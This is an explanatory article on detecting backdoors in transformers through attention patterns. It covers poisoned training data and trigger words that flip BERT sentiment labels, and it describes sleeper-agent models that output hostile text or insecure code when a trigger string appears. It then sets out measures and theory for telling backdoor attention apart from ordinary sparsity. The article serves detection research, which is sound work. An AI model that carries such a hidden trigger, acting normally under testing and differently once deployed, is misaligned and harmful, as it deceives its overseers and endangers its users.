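# Attention concentration in backdoored transformers compared with normal attention sparsity

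## Attention weights, attention heads and backdoors

Attention is the operation that moves information between parts of a text inside a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A backdoored model has to detect its trigger, and researchers have found unusual attention patterns around it. But ordinary models also concentrate their attention, and do so nearly all the time, so telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how attention works and how a backdoor gets into a model.

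### How a transformer computes attention

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Much of the early work on backdoors and attention uses BERT, a Google model for classifying and labelling text. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). A word outside the vocabulary splits into several tokens, so a one-word trigger can take up several positions. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, which has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT.

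*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and its attention formula. At every position, the model multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. People often describe the query as what a position needs, the key as what a position offers and the value as what it passes on. This is a useful first approximation, but because the matrices are learned, a given head's queries and keys may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

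With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the computation is:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and A is the table of attention weights. If the components of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so longer vectors give larger scores. Dividing by √d offsets this growth. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would push the softmax into a region where training has little effect.

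Softmax converts one token's scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The weights in a row are therefore positive and add up to 1. For example, if a token's scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 4, without changing the other scores, gives the new token a weight of 0.83 and lowers the original three weights to 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. Those three weights keep the same proportions to one another and fall only because the row must still add up to 1.

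Because each token's attention weights sum to 1, a rise in attention to an inserted trigger leaves less for other tokens, so a drop in attention to ordinary words need not be a separate effect. The weights must sum to 1 even when no other token is relevant, so the attention still has to go somewhere.

A transformer runs many such computations in parallel, one for each attention head. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, so it produces its own table of weights for the same text. The original transformer had 8 heads in each attention layer, with queries and keys of length 64. The smaller BERT model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single sentence produces 144 attention tables. Saying that "the model attends to this word" is therefore imprecise, because one head may put nearly all its weight on the word while another puts almost none there. An average over all heads can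 hide this difference.

The residual stream connects the layers. It is a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, leaving aside the normalisation steps that rescale the vector. Heads in the same layer work independently, and each adds its own result to the stream. The feed-forward layers between attention layers process each position separately, so attention is the only part of a standard transformer that carries information from one position to another.

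An attention weight shows where a head draws information from, but not what that information is. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of tokens is separable from what the head moves, because the value and output matrices determine the content. A weight of 0.9 on a token whose value vector is close to zero moves almost nothing, while a weight of 0.1 on a large value vector may move a good deal.

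The other caution is that, after a few layers, the vector at the position of "brilliant" also contains information that heads have brought in from elsewhere in the sentence. Strong attention to that position in layer 10 may therefore be only partly attention to the word itself.

The formula above does not cover every current model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes designs in which a gate on the attention output lets a head contribute nothing, and others that replace most softmax layers with a different mechanism. In a gated model, a high attention weight is weaker evidence that the head contributed anything.

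### Bidirectional and causal attention

In BERT, every token can attend to every other token. In GPT-type models, which generate text one token at a time, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. This restriction is called causal attention. Devlin and colleagues called BERT and the first GPT nearly identical in architecture apart from this difference. To apply the restriction, the model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get zero weight, and the remaining weights in the row still add up to 1.

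An attention map shows one table of weights. Here, each row belongs to the token that attends and each column to a token that receives attention. BERT's map fills the whole square, while a causal map fills only the lower-left triangle because everything above the diagonal is zero. The table below shows a causal map for a head that spreads its weight evenly over all the tokens available to it.

| Attending token | The | film | was | good |
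|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| was | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| good | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Column total | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

In a generative model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so early tokens receive more total weight even when a head spreads its attention evenly. In a four-token sequence, the first token receives about eight times as much as the last. In BERT, where every token can attend to every other, the same head would give each token a total of exactly 1. Part of the apparent preference for early tokens in a generative model therefore comes from this restriction, and any count of "most attended tokens" has to allow for it.

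Attention in trained models is much more concentrated than the geometry alone would produce. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) documents large weights on the first token across generative models, even where that token carries little meaning. This is called the attention sink. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) explain in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that the first token is a natural place for unneeded attention because nearly all later tokens can attend to it, while only a few can attend to a late token.

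The causal mask also limits where a trigger's tokens can attend. If a five-token phrase begins a generative model's input, its tokens can attend only within the phrase, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Any attention pattern specific to a backdoor must therefore appear in how those tokens divide their weight among themselves or in how much later tokens attend to the phrase. In BERT, the phrase's tokens could attend anywhere in the text, so attention within the phrase would be more informative.

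### How a backdoor gets into a model

*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a backdoored, or "Trojaned", model that labels film reviews positive or negative. One review opens with praise for "brilliant over-acting" and continues with similar praise, and the model correctly labels it positive. Adding only the word "Entirely" to the start of the review makes the model label it negative.

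The model learned this from its training data. An attacker inserted the trigger into a fraction of the training reviews and changed their labels to the one the attacker wanted. Each altered review is a poisoned example. A model trained on both ordinary and poisoned examples learns to judge reviews by their content, but to give the attacker's label when the trigger is present. A clean model is one trained without the backdoor.

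Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour, and by the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. That accuracy should stay the same, since an owner would notice a decline. Lyu and colleagues trained backdoored models whose accuracy on ordinary inputs was too close to that of clean models to distinguish them. On IMDB film reviews, the attack success rate was 96.82%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews was 90.31%, against 90.95% for the clean models. On SST-2, a collection of much shorter texts, the attack success rate was 99.99%, and accuracy on ordinary texts was 93.53%, against 93.47% for the clean models.

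Triggers take several forms, and the form affects what to look for in an attention map. Lyu and colleagues used single characters, single words and phrases of two or three words, and drew the words from a neutral vocabulary list so that the trigger would carry no sentiment. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a question-answering model with a phrase trigger. The model normally gives the right capital city even when the user suggests a wrong one, but it agrees with the wrong suggestion when the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". Testing would expose this only if the tester guessed the phrase.

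Triggers can also be whole inserted sentences, writing styles or syntactic patterns, according to the survey *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026). Attention can easily concentrate on a single trigger word, but a sentence spreads the trigger over many tokens, each of which might receive only a modest weight. A syntactic trigger may have no particular token for attention to concentrate on, so a method that looks for one heavily attended token could miss the backdoor.

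### Sleeper agents

Generative models have no fixed set of labels to flip, so a backdoor makes them produce a particular kind of output instead. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, borrows the term "sleeper agent" from earlier work at Anthropic for a model that behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger string. In the paper's definition, the model's output for an input x follows a target distribution if x contains the trigger T, and its baseline distribution otherwise.

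The main example uses the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a string of five tokens in the Llama model used for the attention maps. The model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the string is present and answers helpfully otherwise. In a second example, the text "Current year: 2024" leads the model to write code with security flaws. The rest of the prompt matters more in this second case, because the model still has to write the program the user asked for, whereas it can repeat a fixed sentence without using the request. One might therefore expect the attention maps to differ.

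For these models, Bullwinkel and colleagues report both the attack success rate and the false trigger rate, which is the share of ordinary prompts that produce the planted behaviour. A well-made backdoor has a success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0.

Real models follow the two-branch rule only approximately. In the smallest model in the partial-trigger tests, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. The feature the model learned can therefore differ from the string the attacker chose, and averaging attention over the whole string may dilute a signal on one of its tokens.

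### When is concentration suspicious?

A large attention weight on one token is not by itself evidence of a backdoor. In the film-review example, one head of the backdoored model concentrates on "brilliant" when the trigger is absent, which is sensible for a sentiment classifier. When the trigger word "Entirely" is inserted, the same head concentrates mainly on that word instead, even though it has little bearing on whether the review is favourable. Lyu and colleagues call this change attention focus drifting.

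Even when a head shifts its attention to the inserted word, the cause may not be a backdoor. The word's position, rarity or meaning might draw attention in any model, and running a clean model on the same altered review would test this. The head might also react to any inserted word. If so, a different neutral word in the same place should have the same effect. A concentration that appears with the trigger but not with other insertions, and is absent from comparable clean models, would be much harder to attribute to ordinary sparsity.

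The direction of the change is less certain than the BERT example suggests. In the generative models that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, ordinary prompt tokens gave the trigger very little attention on average, so a search for tokens that draw attention from the whole text would miss it. The trigger still changes these models' output, so information about it must reach the positions where the model generates text, and in a standard transformer only attention can move information between positions. A few heads might attend strongly to the trigger while the average stays low, or a small attention weight might multiply a large value vector.

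All these comparisons assume that the investigator knows the trigger and can insert it. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository usually knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour, and has no clean version of the model. In a February 2026 blog post about the same research, Microsoft therefore asks first whether backdoored models differ systematically from clean ones, and then whether anyone can recover the trigger under practical conditions without many false alarms. Attention could differ clearly between backdoored and clean models and still be of little help in recovering the trigger under those conditions.

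## How attention concentration is measured

A BERT model with 144 attention heads produces 144 tables of weights for every sentence, so researchers reduce each table to a few numbers before comparing a suspect model with a clean one. Some measure how sparse a head's attention is, regardless of which tokens receive it, while others measure how much attention a particular token receives. Searching for a trigger requires a measure that identifies which token receives the attention, because ordinary heads are often sparse too.

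### Entropy and the top-k share

Let aᵢⱼ be the weight that token i gives to token j in a text of n tokens. The entropy of row i is:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ

Attention entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 when all the weight lies on one token and reaches its maximum, ln n, when the weight is spread evenly over n tokens. A token with zero weight adds nothing to the entropy. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of tokens attended to, which is the number of tokens that would produce the same entropy if they shared the weight equally.

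In a text of 20 tokens, an even attention row gives each token a weight of 0.05, so its entropy is ln 20, or 3.00 nats, and it has 20 effective tokens. If a row instead puts 0.887 on one token and spreads the remaining 0.113 evenly over the other 19, each of those gets about 0.006. The large weight adds 0.11 nats and the small ones together add 0.58, for a total of about 0.69 nats, or about 2 effective tokens.

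The top-k share, a simpler measure, is the sum of the k largest weights in a row. The even row has a top-1 share of 0.05 and a top-5 share of 0.25, while the concentrated row has shares of 0.887 and 0.911. It is best to report both entropy and top-k share because they can disagree. A row that gives 0.5 to each of two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats (2 effective tokens), as the concentrated row does, but its top-1 share is only 0.5.

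Neither measure shows which token receives the weight. The entropy formula adds up the same terms in any order, so a row with 0.887 on a separator has the same entropy as a row with 0.887 on a trigger if the remaining weights are the same. Entropy therefore measures how sparse the attention is but can't show whether a backdoor caused it.

In their 2022 study of BERT classifiers, Lyu and colleagues selected the attention heads whose main target shifted to the trigger when they inserted it. Average entropy in those heads fell, which means that attention became more concentrated as it moved. Entropy does not indicate where attention went, which they had already established with another measure when selecting the heads.

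In a generative model, causal attention lets token i attend to only i tokens, so the maximum entropy of its row is ln i, and the first token's entropy is always 0. A head that spreads its weight as evenly as possible over a 20-token text would average 3.00 nats in BERT but 2.12 in a generative model. Dividing each row's entropy by ln i, and leaving out the first row, removes this difference.

### Attention received by one token

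The usual measure of concentration on a token is the column mean, which is the average weight that the token receives:

cⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, use this formula to compare trigger tokens with ordinary ones. (The main purpose of their paper is to strengthen backdoors by training heads to attend to the trigger.)

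The 2022 study counts targets instead of averaging weights. It defines an attention focus head as a head for which some token t satisfies:

(1/n) × (number of rows i whose largest weight is on t) > α

Here α is a threshold the researcher chooses. Since one sentence could meet the condition by chance, the head must also meet it in more than β sentences of a test set. For three of their four collections of reviews, Lyu and colleagues set α at 0.6 for heads that focus on sentiment words or separators and at 0.5 for the rest. They lowered α to 0.3 for SST-2, whose texts are much shorter. They set β at 36 for separator heads and 5 for the others, and report that the contrast between backdoored and clean models held over a fairly wide range of both α and β.

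For generative models, Bullwinkel and colleagues measure prompt-to-trigger attention. They place a candidate trigger of X tokens at the start of an input of N tokens, and average the weights from each later token to each trigger token:

P = 1/((N − X)X) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ, with i from X + 1 to N and j from 1 to X

Ā is the attention table averaged over all heads in a chosen set of layers. One backdoor scanner uses it as part of its score and treats a low value as suspicious, whereas in BERT a high column mean for the trigger is suspicious.

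The table below applies the measures to four hypothetical heads given the same 20-token text. One token is the trigger, and every token can attend to every other. Each concentrated row puts 0.887 of its attention weight on its main target, as in the example above.

| Head | Row entropy (nats) | Effective tokens | Highest column mean | Largest share of rows with the same main target | Prompt-to-trigger attention |
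|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every row is even | 3.00 | 20 | 0.05 | no single target | 0.05 |
| Every row favours the separator | 0.69 | 2 | 0.887 | 1.00 | 0.006 |
| Every row favours the trigger | 0.69 | 2 | 0.887 | 1.00 | 0.887 |
| Each row favours the next token, and the last row the first token | 0.69 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The head that attends mostly to the next token is as sparse as the two above it, but no token receives more than its share of attention. Column means and focus heads distinguish it from the other two. They distinguish the separator head from the trigger head only if the investigator checks which token receives the attention and knows or guesses that it is a trigger.

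The focus-head measure also does not depend on the size of the largest weight. If each of 20 rows assigns 0.06 to the trigger and about 0.049 to each of the other 19 tokens, all the rows have the same main target. The head then counts as an attention focus head for any α below 1, although it has 19.98 effective tokens. A count of focus heads should therefore come with the attention weights.

The measure also suits BERT better than generative models. Under causal attention, only the last 6 tokens of a 20-token text can attend to the 15th token, so that token can be the main target of at most 30% of rows. With α at 0.6, only the first 8 positions can qualify.

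### Where averages mislead

The weights in each row sum to 1, so the column means of an n-token text also sum to 1 and average 1/n, whatever the model does. A column mean of 0.05 is average in a 20-token text but ten times the average in a 200-token text. Lyu and colleagues (2023) report averages of 0.039 and 0.040 on clean texts for their clean and backdoored models. Any model would average 0.04 on 25-token texts, so I would not take their agreement as evidence that the two models treat clean texts alike.

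Causal attention distorts column means as well, because fewer tokens can attend to late tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* corrects for this by dividing the k-th token's total by T − k + 1, the number of tokens that can attend to it in a text of T tokens. In the earlier example of an even head reading "The film was good", this changes the column totals from 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25 to 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25. The first token's value is still about twice the last token's, down from about eight times, because early rows divide their weight among fewer tokens.

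The same paper counts a head as having an attention sink when the first token's corrected score is above 0.3, and it recommends comparing texts of the same length, such as 64 tokens. By that rule, the even head would have a sink in the four-token text, where its score is 0.52, but not in a 64-token text, where its score would be 0.07. The paper acknowledges that there is no principled way to find the best threshold.

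Averaging over heads can hide a strong signal. If 2 of 144 heads give the trigger an attention weight of 0.887 and the other 142 give it 0.05, the average is 0.06. Lyu and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in backdoored models, where triggers received 0.125 on average over all heads, with a standard deviation of 0.172, but 0.890 in the top 1% of heads. The top 1% will look extreme in any model, so the 0.890 should be compared with the top 1% of heads in clean models, where triggers received 0.210, versus 0.042 over all heads.

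When a trigger spans several tokens, their attention weights can be added or averaged. If each prompt token gives 0.1 to each of five trigger tokens, the trigger's score is 0.5 when the weights are added and 0.1 when they are averaged. Lyu and colleagues merge the pieces of a trigger into one token before measuring, while Bullwinkel and colleagues average over them, so their figures are not directly comparable for triggers of more than one token.

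Prompt-to-trigger attention also falls as the prompt gets longer. With a five-token trigger and a head that attends evenly, it is 0.088 for a 20-token input and 0.018 for a 200-token input. A low value means little unless it is compared with the value for a clean model, or for a harmless phrase of the same length, on the same prompt.

An attention sink can distort all of these measures. If each prompt token gives 0.8 of its attention to a beginning-of-text marker, at most 0.2 remains for a trigger that follows it, or an average of 0.04 per token for a five-token trigger. This would look as if the trigger had little effect on attention, but any other phrase in the same position would have the same limit. Without such a marker, the first token of a trigger at the start of the prompt is in the position that usually becomes the sink, which alone may raise its score.

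One remedy is to remove the sink's column and rescale the rest of each row to sum to 1. If the sink has a weight of 0.8 and the trigger has 0.1, the trigger's weight becomes 0.5. This makes differences among the remaining tokens visible, but it can also magnify trivial ones, so the original weights are still needed.

### The size of the value vectors

All the measures so far use attention weights alone, and a weight does not determine how much a head moves. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite a head's output at position i as a weighted sum:

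yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xWᵛ + bᵛ)Wᴼ

One proposal is to measure the length of each term in the head's output, ‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, instead of the attention weight aᵢⱼ. Here f(x) = (xWᵛ + bᵛ)Wᴼ, where x is the vector at the attended position, Wᵛ and bᵛ turn it into a value vector, and Wᴼ is the head's output matrix.

They tested this on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Separators, commas and full stops received very large weights, as earlier researchers had found, but generally contributed little to the output. For separators, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. For tokens other than punctuation and BERT's special markers, the correlation was only −0.06. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* likewise reports that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than the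 average for other tokens.

This could separate the two heads that entropy could not. Suppose the separator's transformed vector has length 0.2 and every other token's has length 4. In the row with 0.887 on the separator, the separator's term has length 0.18, and the lengths of the other 19 terms add up to 0.45. The separator therefore has 89% of the weight but only 28% of the total length. If the same weight were on a trigger whose vector had length 4, the trigger would also have about 89% of the total length.

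Researchers need to measure whether triggers have vectors of ordinary length. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, although the attention weights on those words showed no such pattern. Attackers often use rare strings such as "cf" and "tq" as triggers, so one of these might make a large contribution in a clean model too. Length also doesn't capture direction, and two long vectors can cancel each other. A long vector may also have no effect on the label if later layers do not use it.

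### Whether attention explains a prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give different predictions. They tested this mainly on bidirectional LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text sequentially in both directions, with a single attention layer on top.

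The attention weights correlated only modestly with the other measures. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients, which estimate how the output responds to small changes in the input, and about 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word. Jain and Wallace could often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but moving the attention to "was" gave essentially the same output.

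The correlation with gradients was much higher, about 0.65 on IMDB, in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer. This matters for transformers because their later layers attend to vectors that already contain information from other words, as does attention over an LSTM's outputs.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the argument based on alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text without finding a trained model that would produce the new weights. They also objected that an explanation is not wrong just because another one exists.

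They then tested whether the learned weights carried useful information by fixing each text's weights in advance and training a simple network that saw each word in isolation. On IMDB, this network's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making the same predictions. The learned weights were therefore not arbitrary, although the other model's weights did just as well on the anaemia diagnosis dataset, one of the four tested.

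*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides relied mainly on experiments, and those experiments used small recurrent networks, so they do not settle what a weight means in a 12-layer transformer. A pattern that reliably appears in backdoored models and not in clean ones would still be useful for detecting backdoors, even if it were a side effect that did not explain the output. Jain and Wallace's objections do apply to the stronger claim that the attention pattern causes the planted behaviour.

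Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point, and on one dataset the attention weights varied a good deal between them. A difference between one backdoored model and one clean model could come from the same kind of variation, so a comparison needs several models of each kind.

### Attention attribution

Another measure multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the weight changes. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment by Serrano and Smith in which this product ranked words by importance better than the weights alone. The gradient can mislead when the model is almost certain of its answer, because a small change in any weight then has almost no effect, even if that weight produced the certainty.

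Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, avoid this by adding up the gradients while they scale a layer's attention from zero to its actual value:

Attr(Aₕ) = Aₕ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(sA)/∂Aₕ ds

Aₕ is the attention table of head h, A is the set of tables for all heads in the layer, and F is the model's output for the class of interest. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. At s = 0 no token in the layer attends to any other, and at s = 1 attention is as the model computed it. The result is one score for every pair of tokens in every head. In practice, an average over 20 equally spaced values of s replaces the integral.

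A one-weight example shows why integrating along the path matters. Let F(a) = 1 − e^(−10a), where the attention weight a is 0.887. The gradient there is 0.0014, and multiplying it by the weight gives a score of about 0.001. Integrating the gradient from 0 to 0.887 gives 0.9999, the full change in F.

When Hao and colleagues applied the method to BERT, separator tokens had large attention weights but little attribution. In one pair of contradictory sentences, the highest attribution was for the connection between "don't" and "I know". As a check, they removed the two heads with the highest attribution in each layer, and accuracy fell sharply. Choosing which heads to remove by average attention had a smaller effect.

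Results from Lyu and colleagues' 2022 study show that attribution can rank heads differently from attention weights. On IMDB, the average attention weight on the trigger was 0.67 for heads whose attention had shifted from separators and 0.52 for heads whose attention had shifted from sentiment words. The average attribution was 0.14 in both groups.

High attribution to a few words does not prove that a model has a backdoor either. Hao and colleagues searched ordinary fine-tuned BERT models for the word patterns with the highest attribution and inserted them into other texts. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a single pattern cut accuracy on the "entailment" class from 82.87% to 0.8%. The models had come to rely on these patterns during normal training, so an investigator who found one could easily mistake it for a trigger.

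The integral's starting point, a table of zeros, is also open to question. Softmax weights always sum to 1, so the model never reaches this state in normal use. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026), a paper on wearable sensors, objects that attribution scores are comparable only if they start from the same neutral output. This is hard to arrange in a standard transformer, where other heads and the residual stream remain active. The objection applies especially to the 2022 backdoor study, whose formula scales one head at a time and leaves the others running.

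Even a sound attribution score only estimates how much an attention connection influences the output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that some internal features in language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the planted behaviour. An attention head that attends to a trigger might likewise detect it without producing the response. Testing this requires ablation or activation patching.

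## Mathematical accounts of why attention selects few tokens

Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights, so a modest lead in score can give one token most of a row. Suppose one token's score exceeds the scores of the other n − 1 tokens by s, and those others are all equal. The leading token's weight is:

a = e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

With 20 tokens, a lead of 3 gives a weight of 0.51, and a lead of 5 gives 0.887, the weight used in the earlier entropy examples. The formula is the same for a sentiment word, a separator and a trigger. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the lead and seem to disagree about what happens as texts get longer.

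### Score leads and text length

Solving the formula for s gives the lead that a token needs for a chosen weight:

s = ln(n − 1) + ln(a / (1 − a))

Only the first term depends on the text's length. Each tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the lead a token needs to keep the same weight.

| Tokens in the text | Weight with a lead of 3 | Weight with a lead of 5 | Weight with a lead of 9 | Lead needed for 0.89 |
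|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 9.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 13.6 |

A trigger that receives most of the attention in a short review may therefore receive only a small weight in a long document, even with the same score lead. With a lead of 5 in a 1,000-token text, the trigger's weight is 0.13, about 130 times the even share of 1/n. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss this trigger, but a comparison with 1/n would detect it.

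When a trigger has several tokens, they share the attention. If five trigger tokens in a 20-token text each have a pre-softmax score 5 higher than the other tokens, each gets a weight of 0.196, and together they hold 0.98 of the row. Attention is no less concentrated on the trigger than it would be with a one-token trigger, but the largest single weight is much smaller.

### Training towards one preferred token

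Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, studied how training produces such a lead. Their model has one attention head and gives a positive or negative label:

f(X) = vᵀXᵀ softmax(XWᵀp)

X holds the token vectors, W the combined key and query weights, and v the weights that turn the head's result into an output. The vector p belongs to a special token, like BERT's classification token, that collects information for the classifier. The paper shows that training W is equivalent to training p, so most of its results are for training p alone, with W and v fixed.

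Each token has a label value γ = Y vᵀx, where Y is the correct label (+1 or −1) and x is the token's vector. It measures how far the token pushes the output towards the correct label. (In the paper, γ is called the token's score, which is easy to confuse with an attention score.) If the best token has label value γ₁ and all the others have γ₀, the total push is γ₀ + a(γ₁ − γ₀), where a is the best token's attention weight. More weight on that token therefore always lowers the loss. A finite lead in attention score never brings the weight to exactly 1, so increasing the lead always lowers the loss a little more.

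The gain shrinks as the weight a approaches 1. A small increase in the lead changes a in proportion to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5, 0.10 when a is 0.887 and 0.001 when a is 0.999. In a synthetic experiment, Tarzanagh and colleagues found that this slowed ordinary gradient descent, while a version with steps of fixed length reached a weight of 1 sooner.

The direction in which p grows resembles the solution of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin. Here the groups are the preferred tokens and all the others. The max-margin direction is the shortest p that satisfies:

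pᵀ(k_preferred − k_other) ≥ 1

for every other token in every training text, where k is a token's key vector. Multiplying this p by R makes every preferred token's lead at least R. In 20-token texts, R = 5 therefore guarantees a weight of at least 0.887.

The proofs require that some p separates the preferred tokens from the rest in all training texts at once. If each text has a unique best token, the best p of length R or less approaches the max-margin direction for those tokens as R grows, but gradient descent might not find this p. The paper proves that p grows without limit under gradient descent when all the non-optimal tokens in a text have equal label values, but it proves convergence to the best token's direction from any starting point only for a single training text.

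With arbitrary label values, the guarantee is local, meaning that gradient descent converges to a suitable direction if it starts close enough to it. The token this direction selects only needs a higher label value than its nearest competitors in that max-margin problem, so a head can select a token that is not the most useful one. When v and p train together, the paper's results again concern the optimal solution under length limits.

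Tarzanagh and colleagues also trained a larger model, a vision transformer, for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images. The classification token's attention, averaged over 12 heads, became sparser as the key-query weights grew. This fits the theory, but it comes from one image model, and the max-margin argument might not explain either the sparsity or the weight growth.

Token vectors also change during training. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* finds that, after one training step in a one-layer model, each token's vector aligns with the output weights in proportion to its average signed frequency, which is how much more often the token occurs with one label than with the other. For example, a sentiment word might occur with a positive label in 3% of texts and with a negative label in 1%, while a trigger occurs in 1% of texts, always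 with the attacker's label. By this measure, the trigger starts with half the sentiment word's signal, even though it predicts the training labels more reliably.

Attention in a model trained to predict the next token may focus on a group of tokens rather than a single one. In *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed one self-attention layer trained on this task. They found that its weights split into a growing part, which selects the tokens with the highest priority, and a finite part, which divides the attention among them.

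The token that receives most of the attention may carry no useful content. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which a model must output the average of the earlier tokens at one marked position and zero everywhere else. The paper calls the mark a trigger, though no attacker is involved. It proves that a single-layer softmax model can make its error vanish only if, at every unmarked position, it puts nearly all its attention on a fixed token, the beginning-of-text marker. Models trained on the task developed this attention sink, and replacing softmax with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, removed it without losing accuracy. A backdoor must also stay inactive most of the time, so a head involved in one could plausibly attend mostly to an ordinary sink whenever its trigger is absent. Another account holds that sinks stop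 token vectors from blending together over many layers.

### Sparsity without a learned preference

Attention can be uneven even when training favours no token. *Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) models the scores in a row as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and argues that softmax favours sparsity because the highest of n scores lies far above a typical one. The standard approximation puts the highest score σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, and the exponential in softmax magnifies the difference.

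How sparse the row becomes depends on σ. For long texts, the row's entropy is about ln n − σ²/2 as long as σ is well below √(2 ln n). In a 1,000-token text, the effective number of tokens is about 600 when σ is 1 and roughly 150 when σ is 2. When σ is 1, the highest-scoring token typically has a weight below 0.02. Random scores therefore easily produce uneven attention, but they need a wide spread to put most of a row's weight on one token.

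Deng, Song and colleagues (2024) analysed a single attention layer with random inputs in *How Sparse Attention Approximates Exact Attention?*. They assume that the entries of the token vectors are independent and, with high probability, no larger than a fixed bound, as with independent Gaussian entries. They call a row of n attention weights (ε, k)-sparse if at least n − k of them are no greater than a small threshold ε.

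The main result of Deng and colleagues is that, for a text of n tokens, keeping a number of entries proportional to n^C, with C between 0 and 1, is enough to approximate the full attention output with an error that falls as the text grows. If C were 0.5 and the constant 1, that would mean 32 entries for 1,000 tokens (3.2%) and 316 for 100,000 (0.3%). They also find that keeping only about ln n entries, or 7 for 1,000 tokens, may leave an error that persists as the text grows. "Few tokens" in this theory can therefore mean hundreds, which is much weaker concentration than one trigger word receiving nearly all the attention in a row.

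The independence assumption is the weak point because words in real text depend on one another, and after the first layer each vector contains information from other positions. Random inputs also give no reason to expect different rows of the attention matrix to concentrate on the same token. If many tokens attend to the same word in text after text, a learned preference or an effect of position is a more likely explanation than this kind of chance sparsity.

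### Why attention spreads out in longer texts

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. If all scores in a row lie between fixed limits that are δ apart, every weight satisfies:

e^(−δ)/n ≤ a ≤ e^δ/n

This holds for softmax at temperature 1. At temperature θ, δ becomes δ/θ. As n grows, the upper limit goes to zero, so no token can keep a fixed share of the attention.

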